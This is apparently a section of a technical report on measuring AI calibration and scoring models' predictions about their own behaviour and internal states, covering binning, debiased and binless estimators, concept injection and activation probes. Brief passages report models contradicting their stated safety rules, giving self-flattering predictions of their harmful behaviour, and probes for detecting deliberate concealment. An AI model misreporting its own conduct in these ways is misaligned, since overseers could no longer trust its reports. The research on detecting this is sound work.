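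The two scores disagree because of the ten wrong answers at 95%. An answer's Brier score is at most 1, while its log score has no upper limit. If the system had stated 99% for those ten answers, each would have had a log score of 4.61, and a single wrong answer at 100% makes the average infinite. Language models state 100% quite often, so an evaluator who uses the log score for stated confidence needs to cap the stated values, for example at 99%, and report the cap, because the result can depend heavily on it.

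### AUROC

To compute AUROC, the measure of discrimination, the evaluator compares the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong one. The 63 right and 37 wrong answers make 2,331 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,080 pairs, and another 741 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (1,080 + 370.5) / 2,331, or 0.622.

Only the order of the confidences matters here, so the correction that reduced the ECE to zero leaves the AUROC unchanged.

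| Confidences | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 95%, 70%, 50% | 0.11 | 0.138 | 0.241 | 0.732 | 0.622 |
| Always 63% | 0 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.659 | 0.5 |
| Corrected: 75%, 60%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.635 | 0.622 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment because it doesn't measure whether the confidence values themselves are meaningful. That seems too harsh. An office that can check only 30 of every 100 answers needs the errors to have low confidence, but it doesn't need the confidence values to be accurate probabilities. If it checked the 30 answers with 50% confidence, it would catch 15 of the 37 errors, compared with about 11 if it picked 30 answers at random.

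A forecaster can also have excellent discrimination and a bad ECE. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes a hypothetical test on which half the answers are right, and an estimator that assigns 75% confidence to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 and its Brier score is 0.0625, but its ECE is 0.25, the worst of the four estimators compared.

### Wide bins hide errors

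With only three stated values, the choice of bins was obvious. Confidence scores from token probabilities or trained predictors usually differ slightly for every answer, so the evaluator has to choose the bin boundaries. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width by default, while Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 as the most popular choice.

Suppose a system gives half its answers a confidence of 60% and gets 80% of those right, and gives the other half a confidence of 80% and gets 60% of those right. If all the answers go in a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. If each confidence level has its own bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in both bins, so the ECE is 0.2. The confidences separate right answers from wrong ones worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.38.

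Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it, given unlimited answers. They also show that for any choice of bins there is a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In that case the model is overconfident on half the answers in each bin and underconfident on the other half. The case is contrived, but they found a milder version in a real image classifier. Its error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but measuring with finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

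If a system uses only a few round confidence values, the evaluator can give each value its own bin, so errors at different confidences can't cancel. Errors can still cancel between subjects. A system that states 70% might be right 90% of the time on history and 50% of the time on law, and only a separate calculation for each subject would show this.

### Small samples create errors

Narrow bins have the opposite problem and can overstate the error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 200 confidences are spread evenly over ten equal-width bins has about 20 answers in each. In the bin around 65%, 13 of the 20 answers should be right, but by chance the number will often be 11 or 15, a gap of 10 percentage points. The ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. The forecaster's ECE averages about 0.07, although the true error is zero.

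With 2,000 answers, the average falls to about 0.02. For confidences spread evenly like this, it is roughly 0.31 × √(*K* / *N*), where *K* is the number of bins and *N* is the number of answers. The average therefore depends on the number of answers per bin, and a forecaster with 2,000 answers in 100 bins again averages 0.07. Chatterjee and Barber give an exact result for the squared error, which is very close to *K* / (6*N*) unless there are only a few answers per bin. For 200 answers in ten bins, this gives an RMS error of about 0.09.

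An evaluator can estimate the effect for any real test by simulation. The evaluator keeps the system's confidences, randomly marks each answer correct with probability equal to its confidence, and computes the ECE. The average over a thousand repetitions is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated system would get by chance. For the confidences in the 100-answer example, it is about 0.05. The system's ECE of 0.11 is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems, but the system is almost certainly overconfident at 95%. A calibrated system would average two errors on those 40 answers and make ten or more in only about one test in 50,000. The 10-point gap at 70% could easily be due to chance.

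Roelofs and colleagues used simulations to find how much miscalibration a test can detect. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points, and detecting a 2-point error took more than 10,000 answers. Many tests of language models are much smaller than that, so small differences in ECE between systems are often noise.

The two effects bias ECE in opposite directions, and their balance depends on the number of bins. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) adds that the upward bias also depends on accuracy, since chance variation is greatest when about half the answers are right. Among the image classifiers compared in the paper, the more accurate ones had either lower or higher ECEs, depending on the number of bins. An evaluator who tries several numbers of bins and reports only one can therefore often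 make either of two similarly calibrated models look better.

### Better bins and corrections for chance

The easiest improvement is to use equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of answers. With equal-width bins, an overconfident system puts most of its answers in the top one or two, and the others contain so few that their gaps between confidence and accuracy are very noisy. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less biased results than equal-width bins on every dataset they tried. Equal-mass bins suit token probabilities better than stated confidences. If 40 answers all have a stated confidence of 95%, a bin boundary that falls among them splits them arbitrarily.

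Another approach is to estimate how much of each gap is due to chance and subtract it. A debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ) / (*n*ₖ − 1) from the squared gap in each bin. In the 100-answer example, this lowers the squared error from 0.019 to 0.012 and the RMS error from 0.138 to 0.110. (The new RMS error is close to the ECE only by coincidence.) Kumar and colleagues prove that with this estimator, the number of answers needed for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead of with the number of bins.

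The correction applies to the squared error. The adjustment for the ordinary ECE is only a heuristic, though it did well in the paper's experiments. The correction can produce a negative result for a well-calibrated system, because it sometimes subtracts more error than chance contributed. It also can't recover errors that have cancelled out within a bin.

### The monotonic sweep

Roelofs and colleagues propose a method that chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more, one at a time, as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. A fall suggests that the bins have become small enough that their accuracy mostly reflects chance, so the method goes back to the last number of bins that produced no fall.

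In simulations based on real image classifiers, the sweep had about 30% less bias than the debiased estimator, though the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models. When used to choose the best method of correcting the confidences of each of ten models, the sweep agreed with a more careful reference calculation seven times, compared with three for the standard ECE. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, used the sweep on 30 language models because the standard ECE is so sensitive to the choice of bins.

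The sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, and it can fail badly if that isn't true. In the earlier example, where the answers at 60% were right more often than those at 80%, accuracy would fall between the two bins, so the sweep would go back to one bin and report an ECE of 0. Roelofs and colleagues justify the assumption for models trained to assign high probability to the right answer. Their argument doesn't extend to the numbers a chatbot writes when asked how sure it is, so evaluators of stated confidence should look at the reliability diagram before using the sweep.

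### Smoothing

Smoothing replaces bins with a weighted average of the outcomes of all answers, computed at each confidence level. Answers whose confidence is closest to that level get the most weight. The result is a smooth curve on the reliability diagram instead of separate points.

The user normally has to choose how quickly the weights fall off, much like choosing a bin width. SmoothECE avoids this choice. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method smooths the differences between outcome and confidence, and searches for the smoothing width that equals the resulting calibration error. A badly calibrated system therefore gets heavy smoothing and a well-calibrated one gets very little.

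The result is a different measure from ordinary ECE, so the two aren't directly comparable. It has the same loophole, though. *The ACUTE Protocol* shows that it gives a perfect score of 0 to a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy. Smoothing also doesn't always improve on binning. Another smoothing method did far worse than every binned one in the realistic simulations of Roelofs and colleagues, although it was the best of all for perfectly calibrated models.

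### Estimators without bins from 2026

No method can estimate calibration error reliably in every case. Chatterjee and Barber cite a theorem about models whose confidence can take any value in some interval. If the interval includes 50%, the worst-case gap between any estimator's average result and the true squared calibration error is at least 0.125, however many answers the estimator uses. This is because accuracy might jump up and down between nearly identical confidences, and no finite test has enough answers at each value to reveal it. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that states only a few round values, since a long enough test will yield plenty of answers at each one.

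Their own estimator, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence and compares neighbours:

rankECE = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × (*y*ᵢ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ₊₁)

If the system is calibrated, the difference between outcome and confidence averages zero at every confidence level, and so does the product of two neighbouring answers' differences. If answers given at about 95% confidence are right only 75% of the time, the difference averages −0.20 and the product averages 0.04, the square of the gap. The formula never multiplies an answer's difference by itself, so chance variation doesn't inflate the result as it does with binning.

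Chatterjee and Barber prove that, on average, rankECE does not exceed the true squared error, and that it approaches the true value quickly unless miscalibration varies wildly with confidence. They tested it on four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. rankECE came substantially closer to the reference value than binned estimates, which depended strongly on the number of bins.

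The basic formula assumes that no two confidences are the same. When many are tied, the result depends on the arbitrary order of the ties. Averaged over all possible orders, rankECE for the 100-answer example is 0.0119, almost identical to the debiased estimate of 0.0120, so it adds little for stated confidence. Chatterjee and Barber also provide a test of perfect calibration, but it isn't very sensitive with so few answers. In the example, the test statistic averages about 0.66, well below the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level, although simply counting the errors among the answers given 95% confidence shows the overconfidence.

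*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that calibration error is the amount a system's score would improve if its confidences were corrected. In the 100-answer example, correction lowered the Brier score from 0.241 to 0.222, and the difference of 0.019 is the squared calibration error. V-ECE uses a machine-learning model to fit a correction on part of the data and measures the improvement on the rest, repeating this until every answer has been held out once. Because each correction is tested on answers that weren't used to fit it, fitting chance variation can't inflate the measured improvement. An imperfect correction improves the score too little, so on average the estimate is at or below the true error.

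They extend the method to the ordinary ECE, for which the correction only has to determine whether each confidence level is too high or too low, not by how much. Suppose it correctly identifies 95% and 70% as too high. Averaging confidence minus outcome over those answers then gives 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11, which is the ECE. If it wrongly took 70% to be too low, the 0.03 would change sign and the estimate would be 0.05.

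In a comparison of 17 estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers, V-ECE estimated the squared calibration error most accurately, statistically tied with one of its variants. For the ordinary ECE, standard V-ECE did no better than 15 equal-mass bins, and a different variant did slightly better than both. Most methods that measured the error on the same data they were fitted to overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for V-ECE and its variants. But the methods that overestimated were better at ranking models by ECE, because an estimator that is consistently too high can still rank models correctly.

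These classifiers used tabular data, most were already well calibrated, and the smallest test had 915 answers. The true calibration errors also came from another model's predictions, since nobody knows them for real data. For a language model that states its confidence in round numbers on a few hundred questions, the evidence so far gives little reason to prefer V-ECE to one bin per value with a correction for chance.

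### Systems with different accuracy

An evaluator should not rank systems of different accuracy by ECE alone, as Ghosh and Panday's results illustrate. If two systems state 95% confidence in every answer, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.15, and their Brier scores are 0.363 and 0.183. The second system is less overconfident, but only because it is more accurate on this subject. It would be just as overconfident as the first on questions hard enough to lower its accuracy to 60%.

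Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found this pattern in practice. They compared small models with large ones, and models that reason at length with those that don't, on five sets of questions. Larger differences in accuracy went with larger differences in ECE, and the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.67. They then tried to remove the effect of accuracy, mainly by comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or by giving one model's right and wrong answers different weights so that its accuracy matched the other's. In some settings, this changed which model ranked as better calibrated in more than half of the comparisons.

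Those reversals are hard to interpret, because the adjustments can make a calibrated system look miscalibrated. Suppose two systems are perfectly calibrated: one is right 80% of the time and always assigns 80% confidence, and the other is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60%. If the evaluator reweights the first system's answers so that its accuracy is 60%, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.2, and it looks much worse than the second. A reversal therefore shows that the original ranking depended on accuracy, but the new winner may not be better calibrated.

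Reporting accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC together is more informative. In the example of the two systems that always give 95% confidence, both have an AUROC of 0.5, which shows that their confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The evaluator can also compare each system's Brier score with its uncertainty term, which is the Brier score the system would get by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. If the system's actual Brier score is higher, as in the 100-answer example, users would do better to rely on its overall accuracy than on its individual confidence scores.

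The system with the lower ECE may not be the more useful one. Minderer and colleagues compared two image classifiers, one 8 percentage points more accurate and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. They assigned a fixed penalty for each image a classifier declined and a higher penalty for each mistake. The more accurate classifier had a lower overall penalty at every rate of declining up to 70%.

### Which figures to compute

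The choice depends on how people will use the confidences.

| Purpose | What to compute | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether users can take "90%" literally | Reliability diagram with counts, and ECE | How large an ECE luck alone would produce |
| Decide which answers to check | AUROC, and the share of errors caught for a given amount of checking | Neither shows whether the percentages are accurate |
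| Choose between methods of getting a confidence for the same answers | Brier score and its three parts | A correction needs fresh answers for a fair test |
| Give very confident errors extra weight | Log score | Confidences of 0% and 100% need a cap |
| Detect a small calibration error in token probabilities | Debiased error with equal-mass bins, and rankECE or V-ECE as a check | The test may need thousands of answers |
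| Compare systems of different accuracy | Accuracy, average confidence, ECE, AUROC and Brier score together | No single figure is a fair ranking |

When a system states its confidence on a few hundred questions, the best starting point is a table with one row for each confidence value it used. Readers can calculate every measure in this section from that table, except those that depend on the order of the answers. For token probabilities, the evaluator should publish the confidence and verdict for each answer if possible. If not, the report needs to give the number and type of bins, the number of answers and the exact formula. It should also give the result for at least one other number of bins, because a difference between systems that disappears with 20 bins instead of 10 is not worth reporting.

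## Predictions about a system's behaviour and internal activity

An evaluator needs an independent check to score a prediction, and some checks are better than others. The evaluator can check a prediction about behaviour by running the system. For a prediction about internal activity, the best check is a record of a change that an experimenter deliberately made to that activity. Without such a record, the evaluator has to measure the activity with an instrument that also needs checking. Researchers don't agree on what would count as a check for some reports, such as a model's claim to enjoy writing poetry.

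### Stated rules and actual refusals

In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their own safety policies for 45 categories of harmful request. A judge model then sorted the descriptions into types. An absolute rule allows no exceptions, a conditional rule names some, and an adaptive rule also depends on framing, such as whether the request is for fiction. A description too vague to test counts as opaque. Mittal then sent the models harmful requests in new conversations. The consistency score is the share of testable requests on which a model did what its stated rule predicted.

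| Model | Consistency | Opaque categories | Refused, original requests | Refused, reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 13 of 45 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 0 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 0 | 56% | 19% |

Mittal concludes that reasoning models follow their stated rules more reliably but fail to state a clear policy for 29% of categories. The evidence is thin, because o4-mini was the only reasoning model tested. Its descriptions classed as opaque include replies like "I'm sorry, but I can't share that", which leave open whether the model could have described a policy. The 13 categories with opaque descriptions don't count towards its score of 0.80. The judge was DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models tested, although Mittal describes it as external to them.

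A more serious problem is that all three testable types of rule predict a refusal for these harmful requests, and every violation in the results came from these requests. The score therefore depends mostly on how often a model refuses. Someone who predicted a refusal every time, without asking the models anything, would have made the same predictions. The study shows that a model's claim that it will never help with something is often false, especially for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, but it is weak evidence that o4-mini describes its own rules more accurately than the other models.

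### Is the prediction about this model?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares models' self-assessments with predictions made without using the model. It covers nine behavioural tests and 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each MMLU subject when the user objects. The model predicts these rates, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no match.

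| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

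Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions of its behaviour than asking it about AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to objections 0% of the time in every subject. Showing a model its own past results improved its predictions, but a different model that saw the same results made better ones.

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for a generic agent. The newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour than the smaller ones, though the results don't rule out a small improvement.

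A model's statement that it would not do something is therefore best read as a forecast about AI assistants in general, biased in its own favour. An evaluator who can't test the behaviour directly would do at least as well by asking about a generic agent or by measuring a similar model.

### Training a model to predict itself

Training can improve models' predictions on narrower questions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as an unfinished sentence ending in "the summits of Mount" and asked what the second character of their continuation would be. A model that would have written "Fuji" should answer "u", without writing the word first. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%.

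That improvement could come from learning general patterns in the examples, which another model could learn too. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples did not close the gap.

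Such an advantage is evidence of privileged access, meaning that a system can get information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence cannot. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. The model then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%.

They also tested calibration. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Its predictions of the second character should then be "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On a task with lists of animals, training reduced Llama's average error in these frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while the outside model's error only fell to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about the frequencies.

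The ability did not extend to more useful questions. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the length of a reply. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether hints or objections would sway its answers, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better, at 76.5%. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model can work out a short answer internally and report one of its properties, which would not work for long answers. They acknowledge that for short answers, an evaluator can simply run the prompt instead.

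Another problem, which Blandfort and Pawar ran into, is that training a model on a record of its own behaviour changes that behaviour, so the model partly describes an earlier version of itself. An evaluator has to measure the behaviour again after training before scoring the predictions.

Later tests of privileged access have given conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and each other's, and the other model did as well as the one being described. *Me, Myself, and π* found a self-prediction advantage without any special training, on tasks such as naming a particular word in an upcoming reply. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanation of an answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

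Such advantages are hard to interpret because an outside model may do badly just because it is very different from the target. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for the similarity between two models' internal predictions and finds no evidence of privileged access. The evidence so far fits the conclusion of a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

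### Injecting a concept

An experimenter can test a model's reports about its internal activity by creating the activity and asking the model about it. The best-known version is the concept-injection experiment in Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The experiment changes a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies.
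2. Subtract the average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the concept.
3. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher may have injected a thought into the model's activations, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. On injection trials, add the vector to the activations at one layer of the network, at a chosen strength, while the model reads the question and replies. On control trials, add nothing.
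5. Have another model grade the reply. To succeed, the model has to report an injection before it mentions the word, name the right concept and write coherently.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. It mostly failed to report weaker injections, and much stronger ones produced garbled text. The same vectors did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. The commercial Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, although their actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

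Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect, but the detection rate depends heavily on the details of the experiment. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports no false alarms in 30 control trials with a Qwen model or in 50 with a Llama model. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B and found an average detection rate of 38.2%. The model detected 55 concepts, including garlic and thunderstorms, at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others, including irony and mirrors. Testing different concepts could therefore produce almost any average.

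The prompt matters just as much. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was 75.2% accurate at judging whether an injection had occurred. When the prompt included a document supporting the claim that models can introspect, its accuracy fell to 37.9%, mainly because it falsely reported an injection on 97% of control trials.

### What the model detects

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an injection makes the model's state unusual, so a model could achieve a good detection rate by noticing that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they still failed to tell injections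 from altered prompts.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight models with up to 15 billion parameters could not detect interventions in their computation. Their answers about whether something had altered it had an AUROC of about 0.5007, almost exactly chance. A simple classifier that read the same activations detected the interventions with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the activations contained the information. A model trained specifically to report interventions was almost perfect, so the test was sensitive enough to detect this ability.

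One of the eight, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but stated lower confidence when Ferrara had interfered with it (AUROC 0.647). An evaluator who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have missed the difference.

Ferrara's negative result doesn't contradict the positive ones. It came from models smaller than Gemma3-27B or Llama-3.1-70B and from several kinds of intervention, including changes to individual components of the network. But it shows that a model can contain information that it doesn't report when asked.

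### Reporting the sampling temperature

Sampling temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. The evaluator sets it, and so knows whether a model reports it correctly. In an earlier experiment by Comşa and Shanahan, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then appeared to report correctly whether its temperature was high or low. They counted this as introspection because the temperature had affected the report.

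In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, so their reports were apparently based on the style of the text.

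Song and colleagues then gave each sentence and its prompt to the other models and asked them to judge the temperature. The model that had written the sentence did no better than the others, and none did better than chance. Any test of self-report needs this control. Song and colleagues compare a report that fails it to a patient announcing a fever after reading a thermometer. The patient may be right, but anyone else could reach the same conclusion from the thermometer.

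One proposal counts a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is necessary because an outsider with unlimited computing power and full access to the model could always run a copy of it.

The outsider can be simpler than a language model. In some experiments, researchers show a model examples with labels calculated from its activations, and the model has to predict the labels of new examples. Singh and colleagues matched the models' accuracy with simple classifiers that used only the input words. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label.

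### Reports that nobody can check

For most questions people would like to ask a model about its internal states, there is no setting to compare the answer with. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* describes an old objection from philosophy, that a person's introspective report can't be checked against anything outside that person's head. If the objection holds, such reports can't be calibrated. Some outside instruments have the same weakness. For example, a classifier that rates how pleasant or unpleasant an action is for a model has to learn from labels that somebody chose without an objective signal to base them on.

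Training may also determine what a model reports, whatever its internal state. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked 115 models two kinds of question in 4,595 conversations. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations when asked to choose a creative-writing prompt purely for their own enjoyment, and denied having experiences in 18.0% when later asked to describe the quality of their thinking. The two rates were 5% and 85% for GPT-5.1, and both were between 82% and 95% for models in the Qwen 3.5 family.

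DeTure attributes the denials to training and considers them false reports. The large differences between developers suggest that training matters, but the survey doesn't compare the same model before and after training. It also doesn't show that the denials are false. A model can follow an instruction to suggest a writing prompt whether or not it has preferences. Answering the two questions differently isn't a contradiction either, since a system might have stable preferences and no experiences.

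Anthropic's injection experiments provide better evidence about training, because they compared versions of the same models with different post-training or none. Models without post-training had fairly high false-alarm rates and showed no overall ability to detect injections. Versions post-trained to minimise refusals sometimes gave many false alarms where the commercial versions gave none. Post-training can therefore change how readily a model reports an internal event, even when none has occurred.

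One reply to the objection is to ask models about internal states that can be checked. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* uses models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A typical question is which expert the model's 17th layer ranked highest for the word "cat". With 256 experts, a random guess is right about 0.4% of the time. The model's text doesn't reveal the answer, but anyone with access to the network can look it up. Models can learn to answer such questions, but testing them on these questions alone can't show whether that learning makes their other reports more accurate.

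In another reply, Singh and colleagues agree that correct reports are not enough, because a simple rule could also detect injections by raising an alarm whenever the activations became too large. But researchers can observe every computation in a language model, unlike in a human brain, so they can look for the mechanism that produces a report as well as score its accuracy.

### Reading activations with a probe

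An evaluator with access to the activations doesn't have to ask the model at all. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a score *z*. The logistic function turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. Ferrara used a linear probe to show that the activations contained a trace of the interventions.

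In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name or date in a large set of replies and label it as supported or not. The probes learned to predict these labels from the activations for each token. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because often only one of them is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

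On long replies from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method based on agreement between sampled answers. A version of the probe that also made small trainable changes to the model reached 0.90. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss more complex patterns in the activations and uses nonlinear probes instead.

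These results are good but not good enough to rely on. The better probe caught 72% of the invented items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. The labels were also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in correct text, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

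The probes also worked almost as well on text written by other models, with an AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. They seem to detect general signs of invented facts more than anything specific to the model that wrote the text. This makes them more widely useful, but it also means a high score is not direct evidence that that model "knew" it was inventing something.

The probe's output, a number between 0 and 1, may not be a calibrated probability even if its AUROC is high. The output also reflects how common invented items were in the training data, and Obeso and colleagues deliberately used prompts that produce many of them. In ordinary use, where invented items are rarer, the probe would tend to overestimate the risk that an item is invented.

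If only the frequency has changed, the evaluator can correct for it by converting the probability to odds:

corrected odds = probe's odds × (odds in use / odds in training)

Suppose half the items in the training data were invented, and the probe gives a new item a 90% probability of being invented, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 5% of items are invented in ordinary use, the odds before using the probe are 1 to 19. The corrected odds are then 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. The correction assumes that invented items look the same to the probe in both settings, and that genuine items do too, so the evaluator still needs to check it on newly labelled cases.

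### False alarms for rare states

The effect is much stronger for rare states. Suppose a probe detects 95% of the conversations in which a model is deliberately concealing something and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. If concealment occurs in 0.1% of conversations, the probe detects 95 of the 100 cases in every 100,000 conversations. It also gives 999 false alarms in the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

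If concealment occurred in 10% of conversations, about 91% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. Results from a test set in which half the cases involve concealment are therefore a poor guide to how much to trust an alarm in use.

The probe may still be useful, because people who review its alarms would find 95 of the 100 cases by reading 1,094 conversations instead of 100,000. But an alarm alone doesn't establish that a conversation is one of those cases.

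If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, about half the alarms would be correct. But showing that the rate is that low takes roughly 3,000 control cases with no false alarms, and Anthropic ran only 100 control trials per model. If a state is present in 0.1% of cases, the detection rate is 20%, and the false-alarm rate is between 0 and 3%, then anywhere from under 1% to 100% of reports of that state could be correct.

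### Scoring these predictions

The right score depends on the form of the prediction and on the check available.

| Prediction | Independent check | Score | What it has to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system will do on one prompt | Run the prompt | Accuracy, or the Brier score for a probability | The most common response, and another model trained on the same records |
| How often it will do something | Run the situation many times | Average error, direction of the error, and correlation | A question about AI agents in general, and other models' measured behaviour |
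| Whether someone altered its internal state | The experimenter's record | Detection and false-alarm rates together, or AUROC | Trials with a manipulated prompt, and a model that sees only the text |
| Whether a state is present, according to a probe | Labels from another source | Reliability diagram on new cases, and share of correct alarms at the expected frequency | A classifier that sees only the text |

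Predicted rates need more than one score. A model that always predicts 0% for something it does 2% of the time has an average error of only two percentage points, but Blandfort and Pawar score such constant predictions as having zero correlation. They also report the average error and its direction. The direction shows whether a model understates its harmful behaviour.

The measured rate is uncertain. If a system correctly gives a 60% chance that it would drop its coke answer after an objection, it will often do so in 10 or 14 of 20 conversations instead of the expected 12. Blandfort and Pawar allow for this by estimating the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could achieve with these noisy measurements. When the models could see the test questions, their predictions of their own behaviour typically reached about 27% of that maximum.

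A detection rate alone doesn't show that a model can distinguish injection trials from control trials, because a model that reports an injection on every trial will have a perfect detection rate. A report should give the number of trials and the number of reported injections for both the injection and control conditions, so that readers can calculate how uncertain each rate is.

A prediction can be called calibrated only if someone can observe how often the predicted thing happens. If a model gives a 20% chance that it has experiences, researchers have no set of cases in which to count how often such statements are true. They can still measure whether the figure changes under different wordings or after further training. These tests measure consistency, and a consistent report can be wrong, as Llama-3.3-70B's was when it predicted 0% for every subject.

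When a prediction can only be checked against another fallible judge, the evaluator should name that judge. A probe whose scores match Claude 4 Sonnet's labels is calibrated only to those labels. If the labels miss a fifth of the errors, a score perfectly calibrated to them will understate the risk on those errors.

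## Defining and computing a hallucination rate

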